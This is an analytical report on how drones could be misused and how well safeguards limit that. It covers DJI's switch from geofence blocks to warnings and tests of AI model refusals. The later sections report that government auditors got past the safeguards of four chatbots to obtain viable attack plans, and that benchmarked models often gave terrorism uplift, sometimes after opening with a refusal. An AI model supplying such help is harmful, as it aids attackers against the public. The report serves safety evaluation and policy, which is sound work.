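A detection model's input and output don't show what the user intends. A rescuer looking for a lost walker and a stalker looking for a particular house can submit the same photograph, and both will get the same boxes and scores. Chatbot users have to put their requests into words, which often reveal a purpose, so a developer can train the chatbot to decline some requests. A detection model receives no such request, so its developer can't train it to refuse on that basis. The developer could leave out the category "person", but that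 would make the model useless for rescue work, and users could add the category back, since they routinely train vision models on new categories for ordinary reasons, as the river researchers did.

Once a model is running on someone's own computer, it will label whatever that person shows it, so chatbot-style refusals have no obvious equivalent here. A developer can control who gets the model, or a government can control the aircraft and the people who fly them.

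### The case for publishing, and the case against

Davila and colleagues published their hardware plans, software and training code because small communities cannot afford to develop their own drones, and the team wanted to spare others the thousands of hours it had spent on engineering. The system is meant to detect river ice jams, one of which flooded the Alaskan town of Galena in 2013 and destroyed 169 houses. Forecasters watch for jams from crewed aircraft, which can't cover every river often enough. There was no ice when the team tested the system in September, so it flew with a model that recognised trees instead, and users can change the mission in the same way by loading a different model.

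The same convenience is available to anyone. The paper's ethics statement openly acknowledges this, listing poaching, interference with police and emergency crews, "acts of violence" and the surveillance of marginalised groups among the possible misuses. Davila and colleagues ask developers to be aware of the danger and to press for laws that protect the people most at risk, but they put no restriction on the release. This leaves prevention to governments, which would have to act after the files were public.

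The argument for restricting a software release is strongest when the release saves users the hardest part of the work, as it did for the second rescue team in the earlier example. Open software is already used in war. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers build on public vision models to save time and money, and the drones in Operation Spiderweb reportedly flew with an open-source autopilot.

Withholding a single project may achieve little, however, if others offer the same thing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses game theory to explain why voluntary restraint tends to fail under competition. If each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, all of them go ahead, even when all would have been better off holding back. Dasdan's example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while diplomats discussed limits.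 The model fits volunteers who write software for river surveys less well than it fits armies, because the volunteers are not fighting a war and have less to gain from going ahead. But their restraint would not hold back the states and companies that are competing.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for finished military coordination software than for general components such as autopilots and vision models. The components have many substitutes and a great many peaceful users, so restricting them now would greatly hamper rescuers and surveyors and probably stop few attackers. The makers of finished coordination software still keep it to themselves. CSIS reports that Ukraine's rivals can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes copying its software considerably slower. If a hostile army finds this difficult, a person working alone probably will too.

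### What a demonstration leaves out

Companies choose which flights to publish. Suppose a system works one time in three, an invented figure, and its makers film five attempts. The chance that they will have at least one success to show is:

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

A viewer who sees only the film of a successful run can't tell that this system sometimes fails. Combat use is better evidence, because soldiers would presumably stop using equipment that kept failing, but most published figures still come from the manufacturer and the units that chose its product.

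The people in the film are also not typical users. Fink and Westlake, who have every reason to promote the technology, describe autonomy as one part of a larger operation that needs checked intelligence, planning, communications and someone accountable for the result. They write that if one of these fails, the drone's sophistication may not matter, and they warn that autonomy does not make up for bad information and can "accelerate the consequences". A person working alone would have to supply all of this themselves.

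The staff also have tacit knowledge of how equipment behaves in real conditions. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think that people acquire this knowledge in war zones rather than from open AI sources, and that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread from conflicts so far. They also cite reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training. If the reports are true, well-funded groups with access to the same free software as everyone else still thought the training was worth joining a war to get.

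The main evidence on the other side is how quickly soldiers learn. CSIS found that training on drones with autonomous features takes between 30 minutes and a day, compared with many hours of flying before. It also found that autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20%; from 10%, it would be seven- to eightfold. Either is a large improvement, and most of it seems to come from needing less piloting skill. These figures are a reason to doubt that flying will always be the hard part.

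They describe soldiers who receive a finished system from a manufacturer, along with instructors, spare aircraft and technical support. The half hour of training doesn't include integration and testing, which other people have already done. Such systems were also scarce. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. For an untrained person outside an army, the short training time would matter only once they could obtain a complete system. The 18 pilots at Gao would then be a poor guide to how many people a massed attack requires.

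## Geofencing before and after manufacturers changed it

A complete consumer drone comes with the manufacturer's software, including any geofencing. For about a decade, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, blocked flights near airports and other sensitive places. It then replaced the blocks with warnings, so comparing the periods before and after the change offers a test of how effective the blocks were.

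### How the blocks worked

Geofencing software compares the drone's position from satellite navigation with a stored map of restricted zones. DJI's early system warned the pilot and stopped the drone from entering a restricted zone, according to Fortune (2015).

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for consumer drones. DJI (2025) describes it as a voluntary feature to keep customers from "unintentionally flying in restricted airspace", such as near airports, government buildings and prisons. It was designed for people like a tourist who doesn't know there is an airfield near the hotel. A surveyor with permission to work beside a runway could apply to DJI, and staff would review the request and issue a licence to unlock the zone.

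DJI's map of no-fly zones grew after accidents. In January 2015 a DJI drone crashed in the White House compound. Kedmey (2015) reported that within days DJI promised an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of central Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports.

The zones DJI added over Iraq and Syria in 2017 apparently had a different purpose. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports that they covered large parts of both countries and that DJI had not announced them. An analyst noticed them about two months later. Their timestamps, according to The National, ran from 24 to 27 February, during the offensive to retake Mosul from the Islamic State.

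The zones did not end the group's drone campaign. The National cites reports that the Islamic State was still using armed consumer drones later that spring, as it defended the Syrian town of Tabqa. Haugstvedt's yearly totals don't separate January from the months after the change, and they can't show how many flights the zones prevented, because the group was fighting for its main cities and had strong reason to fly as much as possible. The Islamic State also had its own workshops and years of practice, so a software limit would hinder it less than most users.

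### From blocks to warnings

DJI began replacing its own geofencing map with official data in January 2024, in Britain, Switzerland and eight EU countries (DJI, 2024). Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025. Places DJI had blocked became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but the drone can still fly. In November 2025, DJI announced the same change for all its remaining international markets and said it would retire the unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

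DJI gave several reasons for changing its geofencing. Regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had chosen Remote ID, automated flight approvals and training instead of making geofencing compulsory. The old zones around airports followed an international template that did not always match the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) map. Pilots with official approval still had to wait for DJI's staff, and this delay was most serious for rescue and police crews. *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, The Verge's interview with DJI, reports saving on staff as a further motive.

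Most of these reasons are sound. DJI's claim that geofencing was always for education and never for enforcement is less convincing, because software that stops a drone from entering a zone is enforcing a rule. The zones over Iraq and Syria are also hard to explain as education.

DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, publicly criticised the American change, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. A contributor to Commercial UAV News doubted that Remote ID could replace the blocks, partly because many owners of older drones probably don't comply with it. Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA'S DJI, WORLD'S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to install their own defences. If so, each site would have to pay for protection that DJI had previously funded.

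A few days before DJI lifted its blocks, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles and tore a hole of about three by six inches in its wing. News coverage often linked the accident to the policy change, which came too late to have caused it. The collision does show how dangerous a stray drone can be. Pilots and officials also reported more than 40 drone incursions into the airspace closed for the fires, according to DroneXL (2025).

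### What the sightings show

The FAA collects reports of drones near airports from pilots, police and the public. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives most of the recent totals. The figures for early 2024 and early 2025 come from Drone Industry Review (2025), a trade site that restates FAA data.

| Quarter | Reported sightings | DJI's policy in the United States |
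|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 382 | Blocks |
| January to March 2024 | 327 | Blocks |
| January to March 2025 | 411 | Warnings from 13 January |
| April to June 2025 | 617 | Warnings |
| July to September 2025 | 532 | Warnings |
| October to December 2025 | 304 | Warnings |
| January to March 2026 | 320 | Warnings |
| April to June 2026 | 601 | Warnings |

The near-doubling in Magill's headline, from 320 sightings to 601, is mostly seasonal, because people fly drones more in warm weather. The same months of 2025 had slightly more sightings. First-quarter sightings rose 26% from 2024 to 2025, as the critics would have predicted. In the first quarter of 2026 they fell to 320, slightly below the 2024 level, although the geofencing blocks were still gone. Sightings in the last quarter of 2025 were also 20% below those in the same quarter of 2019.

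These figures show no sign of a large and lasting increase, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed because sightings are a poor measure of flights. In June 2026 the crew of an airliner with 111 people on board reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later a pilot approaching New York's JFK airport reported hitting a drone, but inspectors found no damage. The US Government Accountability Office had already called the accuracy and completeness of the FAA's drone data "questionable" in 2018, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Questions Drone Safety Data* (2018). AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* reports that FAA officials said they could not verify that small drones were involved in most of the 6,000 sightings since 2014.

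Pilots also miss most drones. For an FAA-funded study, *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), Wallace, Rice and colleagues placed Remote ID receivers near several airports. At Daytona Beach in Florida, they detected 335 flights inside the airport's controlled area between February and August 2024. The FAA's database has five sightings around that airport for the first nine months of that year. That is at least 67 detected flights for every report, so a rise in reports may mean only that pilots were looking harder, as they may have been after the Los Angeles collision.

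Counts from drone detectors avoid this problem but have others. Dedrone, which sells detection systems, counted more than 12,600 drones violating no-fly zones around American events in 2024, 8% more than in 2023, according to Commercial UAV News. Unless the company had installed more sensors, violations were already rising while the blocks were in force.

DJI said in January 2025 that there was "no evidence of increased risk" from the change in Europe, but it published no figures with the statement. By then, some European countries had used the new system for a year, while others were only just getting it.

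Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, predicted that incursions into protected airspace would probably increase. Their data end in November 2024, and they acknowledge that the effect is unknown. An earlier study led by Wallace offers some support for this prediction. It concluded that geofencing does little to deter unauthorised flights unless it imposes strict restrictions, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. If so, a warning would be much less effective than a block. But the sample was small, and the pilots' association AOPA noted that Wallace could not tell whether the people flying near runways knew of the danger.

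### The comparison that is missing

No one appears to have published a sound comparison of flights before and after the change. A good one would count flights rather than sightings, using the same receivers in the same places for at least a year before the change and a year after it. The receivers that Wallace and colleagues set up in Indiana and Florida have already recorded most of the year before the change.

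It would also have to separate the effect of the policy from the general growth in flying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DJI flights inside the formerly blocked zones rose from 100 to 150 a month, while DJI flights elsewhere in the same towns rose from 1,000 to 1,200. Flying grew by 20% where nothing had changed and by 50% where the blocks had gone:

effect of the change = 1.50 ÷ 1.20 = 1.25

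The zones would have 25% more flights than general growth explains. Drones from other manufacturers provide a check because DJI's decision did not affect them. If their flights had also grown faster inside the zones than elsewhere, something other than the policy would have been responsible.

Europe offers a second test because DJI changed its geofencing there in three stages. If the blocks had been preventing incursions, the number of incursions should have risen in Germany and France in early 2024, in Finland that summer, and in the remaining EU countries in early 2025.

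A before-and-after comparison faces several practical difficulties. Pilots received the new map only when they updated their app, so the change was gradual. The American market has also changed since then. According to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural extension service, regulators stopped authorising new foreign-made models after 21 December 2025, with some exceptions, though existing models remain legal. Researchers would also need complete records of who had permission to fly. Wallace and colleagues could match only 53% of the flights at Daytona Beach, and 32% of those at Terre Haute in Indiana, to an automated approval. Some of the other flights may have had another kind of permission that the researchers could not see.

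### Unauthorised flights and hostile ones

Even a perfect comparison would mostly measure carelessness, yet police use counts of unauthorised flights as evidence of a growing threat. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank on policing, did so in its September 2026 report *A Clear and Present Danger*. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) gives the report's main figures as 2,800 incursions around National Football League stadiums in the 2025 season, about 23,000 illicit flights a month in New York City, and more than 700 drones seized near stadiums and fan festivals during the 2026 World Cup.

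Each of these numbers is less alarming than it sounds. New York bans most take-offs and landings without a permit, so the total probably includes children flying toy camera drones in parks. PERF's account of the meeting behind the report, *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), applies the 23,000 figure to June and July 2025, which is close to the seasonal peak in the FAA's data.

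The World Cup seizures are the most informative because officers had the drones themselves. There were no reports that anyone had weaponized one. PERF wrote that nobody had been charged over their use, though SmarterArticles notes that at least one operator has since reportedly faced federal charges. At the PERF meeting, an FBI official, Micheal Torphy, estimated that about 99.5% of the people the bureau encounters are "careless and clueless". The remaining 0.5% includes people who deliberately break the rules to get a good video, so not all of them intend to kill.

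The total number of unauthorised flights is a poor guide to the danger from attackers. Suppose a city has 10,000 such flights a month, one of which is hostile. If the end of geofencing adds 2,000 careless flights, the total rises by 20% but that danger does not change. If the number of hostile flights doubles instead, the total rises to 10,001, a change too small to notice.

PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, has a point when he warns against mistaking "the absence of an attack for the absence of a threat". *The White House drone plot is a warning law enforcement can't ignore* (Goldenberg, 2026) discusses a plot linked to an event at the White House in June. Seizing 700 harmless drones can't rule out a rare dangerous one. If one in every 230 drones had been armed, officers would still have had about a 5% chance of seizing 700 without finding any that were.

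Careless flights also affect security indirectly. According to a report quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, even a pilot who only wants an overhead video distracts officers from other possible threats. If geofencing prevented some of these flights, police had fewer drones to check and a better chance of noticing an unusual one. This may have been its most useful effect against attackers, although it was never likely to stop many of them directly.

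### Remote ID, registration and police powers

DJI presents Remote ID as part of the replacement for its blocks. Police Chief Magazine's *The New Realities of Drone Proliferation* explains that Remote ID lets police with a receiver see where a drone and its pilot are, and that registration links the drone to an owner. An officer can then go and talk to the pilot, but Remote ID does not stop the drone from flying. Torphy called it a "99 percent solution" because it deals with the careless majority.

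Penalties deter the same people. The FAA can fine a pilot up to $75,000 per violation, and it reports fines of $1,771 to $36,770 in one group of 18 cases from 2023 to 2025. A wedding photographer will take such a fine seriously, but someone who expects to be killed or imprisoned will not.

From 2026, China's rules tie a drone's activation to registration under the owner's real name. This is closer to what Dass recommends against lone attackers, which is keeping records that let investigators trace who has a drone. A record made before a flight could help police who are already investigating a suspect, whereas a geofence matters only when the drone reaches a restricted zone. Registration reduces privacy for millions of ordinary owners, and it is too early to know whether it prevents attacks.

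Until December 2025, only federal agencies in the United States could legally detect and stop threatening drones. The Safer Skies Act, passed that month, extends this authority to local police once federal officials have issued guidance and the officers have completed a two-week FBI course. Training started slowly. PERF wrote in May 2026 that the FBI was teaching its fourth class of at most 16 students, so no more than 64 officers could have qualified by the end of it. The FBI gave priority to World Cup host cities.

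Unlike software limits, police powers don't depend on the pilot's cooperation or the manufacturer's choices. But they apply only where trained officers are present, while a geofence covered every airport on the map at almost no cost to the airport.

### What a block could still do

People can remove the restrictions in a drone's software, and these do not apply to aircraft that people build themselves. Geofencing can therefore stop or delay only someone who buys a finished drone and leaves it unmodified.

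Attackers unskilled enough for a geofence to stop may exist, but they are not typical of the known plots. Dass finds that most drone plots by lone actors have failed, but does not attribute any of the failures to a geofence. Dass also notes that several suspects had technical backgrounds, including an engineering doctoral student in Britain and a cybersecurity student in Belgium. The authorities stopped both before any attack. A 14-year-old arrested in Türkiye with drone manuals is closer to the unskilled attacker whom a geofence might stop, but investigators intervened first in that case too.

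The old system was useful against someone acting on impulse because unlocking a zone took time and meant applying to a company whose staff would look at the request. The warning that replaced it takes only a moment to dismiss. The change therefore gave up some protection, but probably not much against mass-casualty attacks. A person who can't get past a standard restriction is unlikely to manage a massed attack, and one who gives up on the drone may turn to a knife or a car instead.

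The stronger argument for blocks is that they can prevent accidents. A careless pilot who has no wish to hurt anyone could still hit an airliner, and a block is most likely to stop that kind of pilot. DJI's main objection is that blocks delay people with a legitimate reason to fly, but this delay may be avoidable. The earlier study led by Wallace recommended connecting geofencing to the FAA's automated approvals, AVweb reports. A drone could then unlock as soon as its pilot had official permission and stay blocked for everyone else. A rescue crew with approval would no longer have to wait for DJI's staff.

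## Tests of AI models and their refusals

A geofence works only on a drone that still runs the manufacturer's software. Similarly, several safeguards in AI models work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Most AI safeguards also concern models that people talk to, which differ from the software on a drone in flight. If these safeguards prevent a drone attack, they probably do so while someone is still planning it or writing code for it.

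### What a developer can do

Refusals are the most familiar safeguard. Some developers also run classifiers, separate programs that check chatbot conversations and block dangerous ones.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it. *Threat Intelligence* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. Its investigators learn of suspicious activity from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They then work out what the user was doing and ban the accounts. Monitoring could reveal a purpose that no single request shows, for example when someone spends weeks asking questions about one project that are each harmless on their own.

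The other safeguards apply before release. A developer can test what a model would help people do, and hold it back or add protections if the results are bad. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model learns less about it. Or it can withhold the weights, the files that hold what the model has learned, and offer the model only through its own servers.

| Safeguard | Chatbot on the developer's servers | Open-weight language model | Detection model or autopilot |
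|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Work, with gaps | Last until someone removes them | Nothing to decline |
| Account monitoring | Works, often after the fact | Only if a hosting company does it | No accounts to watch |
| Tests before release | Can lead to changes later | Last chance to act | Harmful and ordinary uses look alike |
| Leaving out training data | Lasts | Lasts after release | Would remove ordinary uses of a detection model |
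| Withholding the weights | Already in place | Too late after release | Too late for public software |

People can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Detection models have no refusals, and neither do autopilots, which receive only a route. A refusal could therefore affect a drone attack only if the attacker used a chatbot. Whether it would stop the attack depends on whether planning or programming is the attacker's main obstacle.

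### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, published a test of how AI models answer would-be attackers. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the main results for 27 models and almost 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave usable uplift compared with a web search, and 57% were full refusals. In another 15% the model began by refusing but then supplied the content, so counting only the opening sentences would greatly overstate the refusal rate.

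By these figures, 43% of responses were not full refusals. If a third of all responses gave usable help, they made up roughly three-quarters of that 43%. The rest were presumably vague or repeated easily found information.

The testers scored how much each answer added to what a competent person could have found online in a similar time, which they estimated by running equivalent web searches with an AI agent. This is a sensible baseline for information. However, the method calls for a separate accuracy check only for answers involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, so an answer about drones might have scored as uplift without being correct.

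The average also depends on which models the testers chose. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight, including two copies that other people had modified to remove refusals, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving these two out would raise the refusal rate only from 57% to about 61%, assuming that every model answered the same number of requests and that every response that didn't comply was a refusal. The weak results were therefore not mainly due to the modified copies. The division between open and closed models doesn't explain them either, since one of the two safest models, Falcon3, comes from a developer that publishes its weights.

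Refusals varied far more by topic. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those on operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. That group is the benchmark's closest match to drone software, but the match is loose. "Autonomous operations" may refer to software agents as much as to aircraft, and the two-thirds figure covers all three topics together.

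The number of responses is also too small for a finding about one model on one topic. The testers covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. If they spread the requests evenly, each model gave:

2,500 ÷ (27 × 26) ≈ 3.6 responses per kind of misuse

One changed answer out of three or four would move a model's score on that topic by at least 25 percentage points. The total for all models is more reliable, provided that the 26 kinds are typical of the rest.

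Compliance with requests for the same technical content ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the wording, so the models were evidently reacting to the wording as well as to the danger. A high refusal rate for explosives may have the same cause, since developers expect such questions and train for them. But greater caution about explosives may also be the right priority if dangerous materials are harder to get than aircraft or software, as Brundage and colleagues implied in their judgement about material controls.

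Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because the testers used only English, asked each question once and never followed up. That is fair as a description of how willing the models were to answer, but it doesn't support the organisation's further claim that the real risk is higher than the results suggest, because a useful answer is only one of many things an attacker needs. The organisation also lists more than 30 cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, linked to over 70 deaths. That total doesn't show how many of those people would have died without the AI, or whether any of the attackers used a drone.

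### The government auditors' covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026. In spring 2026, its staff posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. Unlike the benchmark's testers, they continued after the first refusal.

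Each of the four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours, and the auditors judged the plans viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Safeguards on every platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the auditors got past them.

One of the four plans involved a drone. The plan was to cause economic harm by damaging the grid, so it is not evidence about mass casualties. Both mass-casualty plans used conventional bombs, but the auditors had chosen that scenario, so the result doesn't show that the models would rate bombs as more effective than drones.

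According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the auditors ran the experiment once on each platform and did not disclose which platform gave which result. All four attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a wide range of success rates. If each attempt had only a 47% chance of working, all four would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The tests show that a determined user could defeat the safeguards of all four products that spring. They can't be used to rank the companies, or to estimate how often an impatient or frightened user would succeed.

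The auditors judged whether plans were "viable" by checking only the parts they could check safely, and nobody carried one out. The bomb-squad commander they consulted could say whether instructions made sense, but not whether a beginner could follow them correctly.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* has the most useful finding for judging uplift. Its summary acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it within hours, where a person might have needed weeks or months. A refusal that worked would therefore have delayed the attacker without keeping the information secret. Reading at home is also less risky for an attacker than test flights, which other people can see. Writing the plan faster would not have shortened the pilots' training for the raid at Gao.

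Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which run the four platforms, told the auditors that they test their systems continually and have several layers of protection. ABC News reports that all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work for the auditors, acknowledged the companies' efforts but concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous". The companies' reply is reasonable, because products change quickly and the tests were seven months old when they became public. Repeating the tests would show whether the changes made a difference.

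### Project Fetch

The benchmark and the covert tests measure what models will write. An experiment at Anthropic came closer to measuring what people can do with machines. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed more tasks and took about half as long on average. Only that team made substantial progress towards the final goal of having a robot dog find and bring back a ball by itself. The experiment is relevant to drones because connecting sensors, movement and software is a mild version of the integration work that Choussat considers the last obstacle to autonomous weapons.

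However, the experiment had only one team on each side, which makes it a very weak comparison. Some teams are faster than others for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having a member who is good at debugging. Even if Claude had made no difference, random assignment would have given it to the faster team half the time. The size of the gap makes pure luck less plausible, but an experiment with eight people is too small to measure the effect reliably. The British trial of AI help with cyberattacks had 157 participants, and its estimates for completing a whole attack chain were still mostly inconclusive.

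The participants also differed from the people who worry security researchers. They worked at an AI company, so they were probably much better programmers than the average beginner. Their robot came already built and walked on the ground, where a mistake usually means starting again, whereas the same mistake may destroy a drone.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second round in which a newer model worked with the robot largely by itself. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*, Anthropic ran three trials with Claude Opus 4.7 in which a researcher mainly connected a laptop, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and moves to the next task.

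| Who programmed the robot | Time for the four tasks that all completed |
|---|---|
| Team without an AI model, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 almost alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

AI Beat (2026) reports these times, which make the newer model almost 19 times as fast as the better human team. The table covers only tasks that everyone finished, so it leaves out the hardest part of the original challenge. It also compares a model that can write code in seconds with people who had to read instructions, talk to one another and type. But the trend is too large to dismiss. In 2025 a model made a team of non-experts faster, and less than a year later the newer model needed little human help.

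This result weakens one reason to expect a lone person to fail, because a good model can apparently now supply much of the coding that Paterson and Khalil thought autonomous navigation required. It has little bearing on the need for a place to test, because the model worked with a safe, commercially made robot in surroundings that the company controlled.

### A developer's own drone tests

According to Tech Against Terrorism, governments that review AI models before release concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and treat terrorism as secondary. A model that is very good at writing drone software could still pass such a review. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI leave a similar gap. Where a model assists a person, they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other risks they list concern models that act without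 human oversight or evade control, so the laws would not normally cover help with a conventionally armed drone.

At least one developer has begun to test for such help directly. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes simulations in which models wrote flight software for a small drone and revised it based on how it performed. In the main test, the software had to guide the drone on its final approach to a preselected vehicle. Each model had 540 simulated flights across nine levels of difficulty.

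The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached the vehicle on 80% of flights in the easiest setting and 20% across all nine settings. Over two-fifths of its successes came from the easiest setting. No model could reliably solve the hardest settings. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached the vehicle on 15% of flights in the easiest setting and 1.6% overall.

The 80% is not comparable to the success rate that CSIS found for autonomous navigation in Ukraine, which also reached 80%, because the test used a simulated parked car and the CSIS figure comes from real drones in a war. Anthropic writes that nothing substitutes for testing with hardware, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint for now. The test used one drone at a time and did not measure casualties or coordination between aircraft, which a swarm needs.

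Comparing open-weight and closed models offers some evidence about how much a refusal limits users. A refusal by the best closed model withholds help that a user would struggle to get elsewhere only if open-weight models are worse at the task. In September 2026 they were much worse at this one. That gap may not last, because open-weight models are improving too, and one of them, Kimi K3, already did better than Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's current models.

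The company has an interest in these results because they support its view that models need safeguards on the developer's platform. But it published low scores for some of its own models and admitted that others helped with weapons work, so advertising is less likely to be its only motive. It also introduced new classifiers to block such use. As in the example of the rescue team's photographs, hostile requests are so rare that most alerts from a classifier that looks for drone software will concern surveyors, students and hobbyists.

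### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists conventional weapons as one of seven areas of misuse. Users tried to develop software for weapons including armed drones, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The weapons cases involved users in China, Russia and Yemen.

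The Yemeni users, who were in Houthi-controlled territory, tried to develop advanced missiles and got as far as testing a guided rocket, which failed. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that they did not field a working device. One failed test is weak evidence that AI did not help them, because rockets built by experienced engineers also fail. The test also suggests that monitoring did not catch the work at the planning stage.

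If the users belonged to the Houthi movement, which has Iranian help, the case says little about people without outside support.

Monitoring also showed that AI could spread drone technology indirectly, through theft. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude in a campaign against Ukrainian and European targets, and stole a manufacturer's complete development kit for a drone vision system. The group then spent several days working out how the system was built. Such theft could shorten the delay that encryption causes for rivals who copy drone software. In this case, however, a state stole the technology for its own use, and someone would still have to pass on or leak a finished system for it to reach an armed group.

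Anthropic chose the most notable cases and describes them as untypical, so they are not a representative sample of misuse. Nobody outside the company can tell how many others its investigators missed. Unlike refusals, monitoring can lead to police action, because the company shares what it finds with the authorities, but it has no effect on someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

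Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few measures that remain in place after a model is released. It would probably work less well for drones than for cyberattacks. Much cyberattack material is recognisable because it describes breaking into computers, whereas the relevant knowledge about drones is mostly ordinary engineering, such as how to keep an aircraft level or follow a moving object with a camera. Developers could remove texts about weapons, but if they also removed the engineering, the model would be of little use to a farmer who wants to survey a field.

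### How far refusals can reach

Tech Against Terrorism thinks its results show that developers may be releasing models they can't control afterwards. It wants developers to test for terrorism as a separate category and governments to track the circulation of models stripped of their safeguards, but it doesn't want to ban open models. Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they can do, which suggests that such measures would have modest effects. The covert tests support parts of both positions, because the safeguards failed every time but the models provided only faster access to public information.

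Faster access to information could still help some attackers. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. A refusal or a report to the police might have interrupted someone who was acting alone and had no one else to ask. That is a good reason for developers to improve refusals, though it is unrelated to drones.

Harmful requests about drones are hard to identify because they can look innocent. A film crew and an attacker may both want software that keeps a moving vehicle in the picture, and the attacker need not explain why. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to build a bomb, so a developer can refuse such requests without affecting many legitimate users. This may partly explain why the models in the benchmark refused so many more requests about explosives than about autonomous operations. Better training could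 narrow the difference, but a model that declined every ambiguous request about drones would turn away thousands of legitimate users for each attacker it stopped.

Refusals would make the most difference when someone has several drones and a place to test them, lacks only the programming skill to make them work together, and cannot get that help from an open-weight model. If anyone could download complete coordination software, that person would not need to ask a chatbot, and refusals would lose most of their preventive effect.

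## Interviews with former fighters and court records

Former fighters can recall some of what people who intend violence do with a model's answers and at which step their plans stall, and prosecutors set out some of this in court. Refusal tests can't show it.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed testimony comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who studies technology and terrorism, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in the country's north-east. The interviewees came from both factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and its rival, JAS.

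According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members named six AI tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the factions used the tools before, during and after operations for help with weapons, tactics, secrecy and reviewing what had gone wrong. Some accounts concern explosives carried by drones, but advice about a drone's payload has no bearing on whether several drones can fly together.

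Both factions reportedly set up dedicated AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the units at five to 20 people each. However, a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 that worked in a solar-powered room, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots. They gave their questions to a commander or the unit, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answers.

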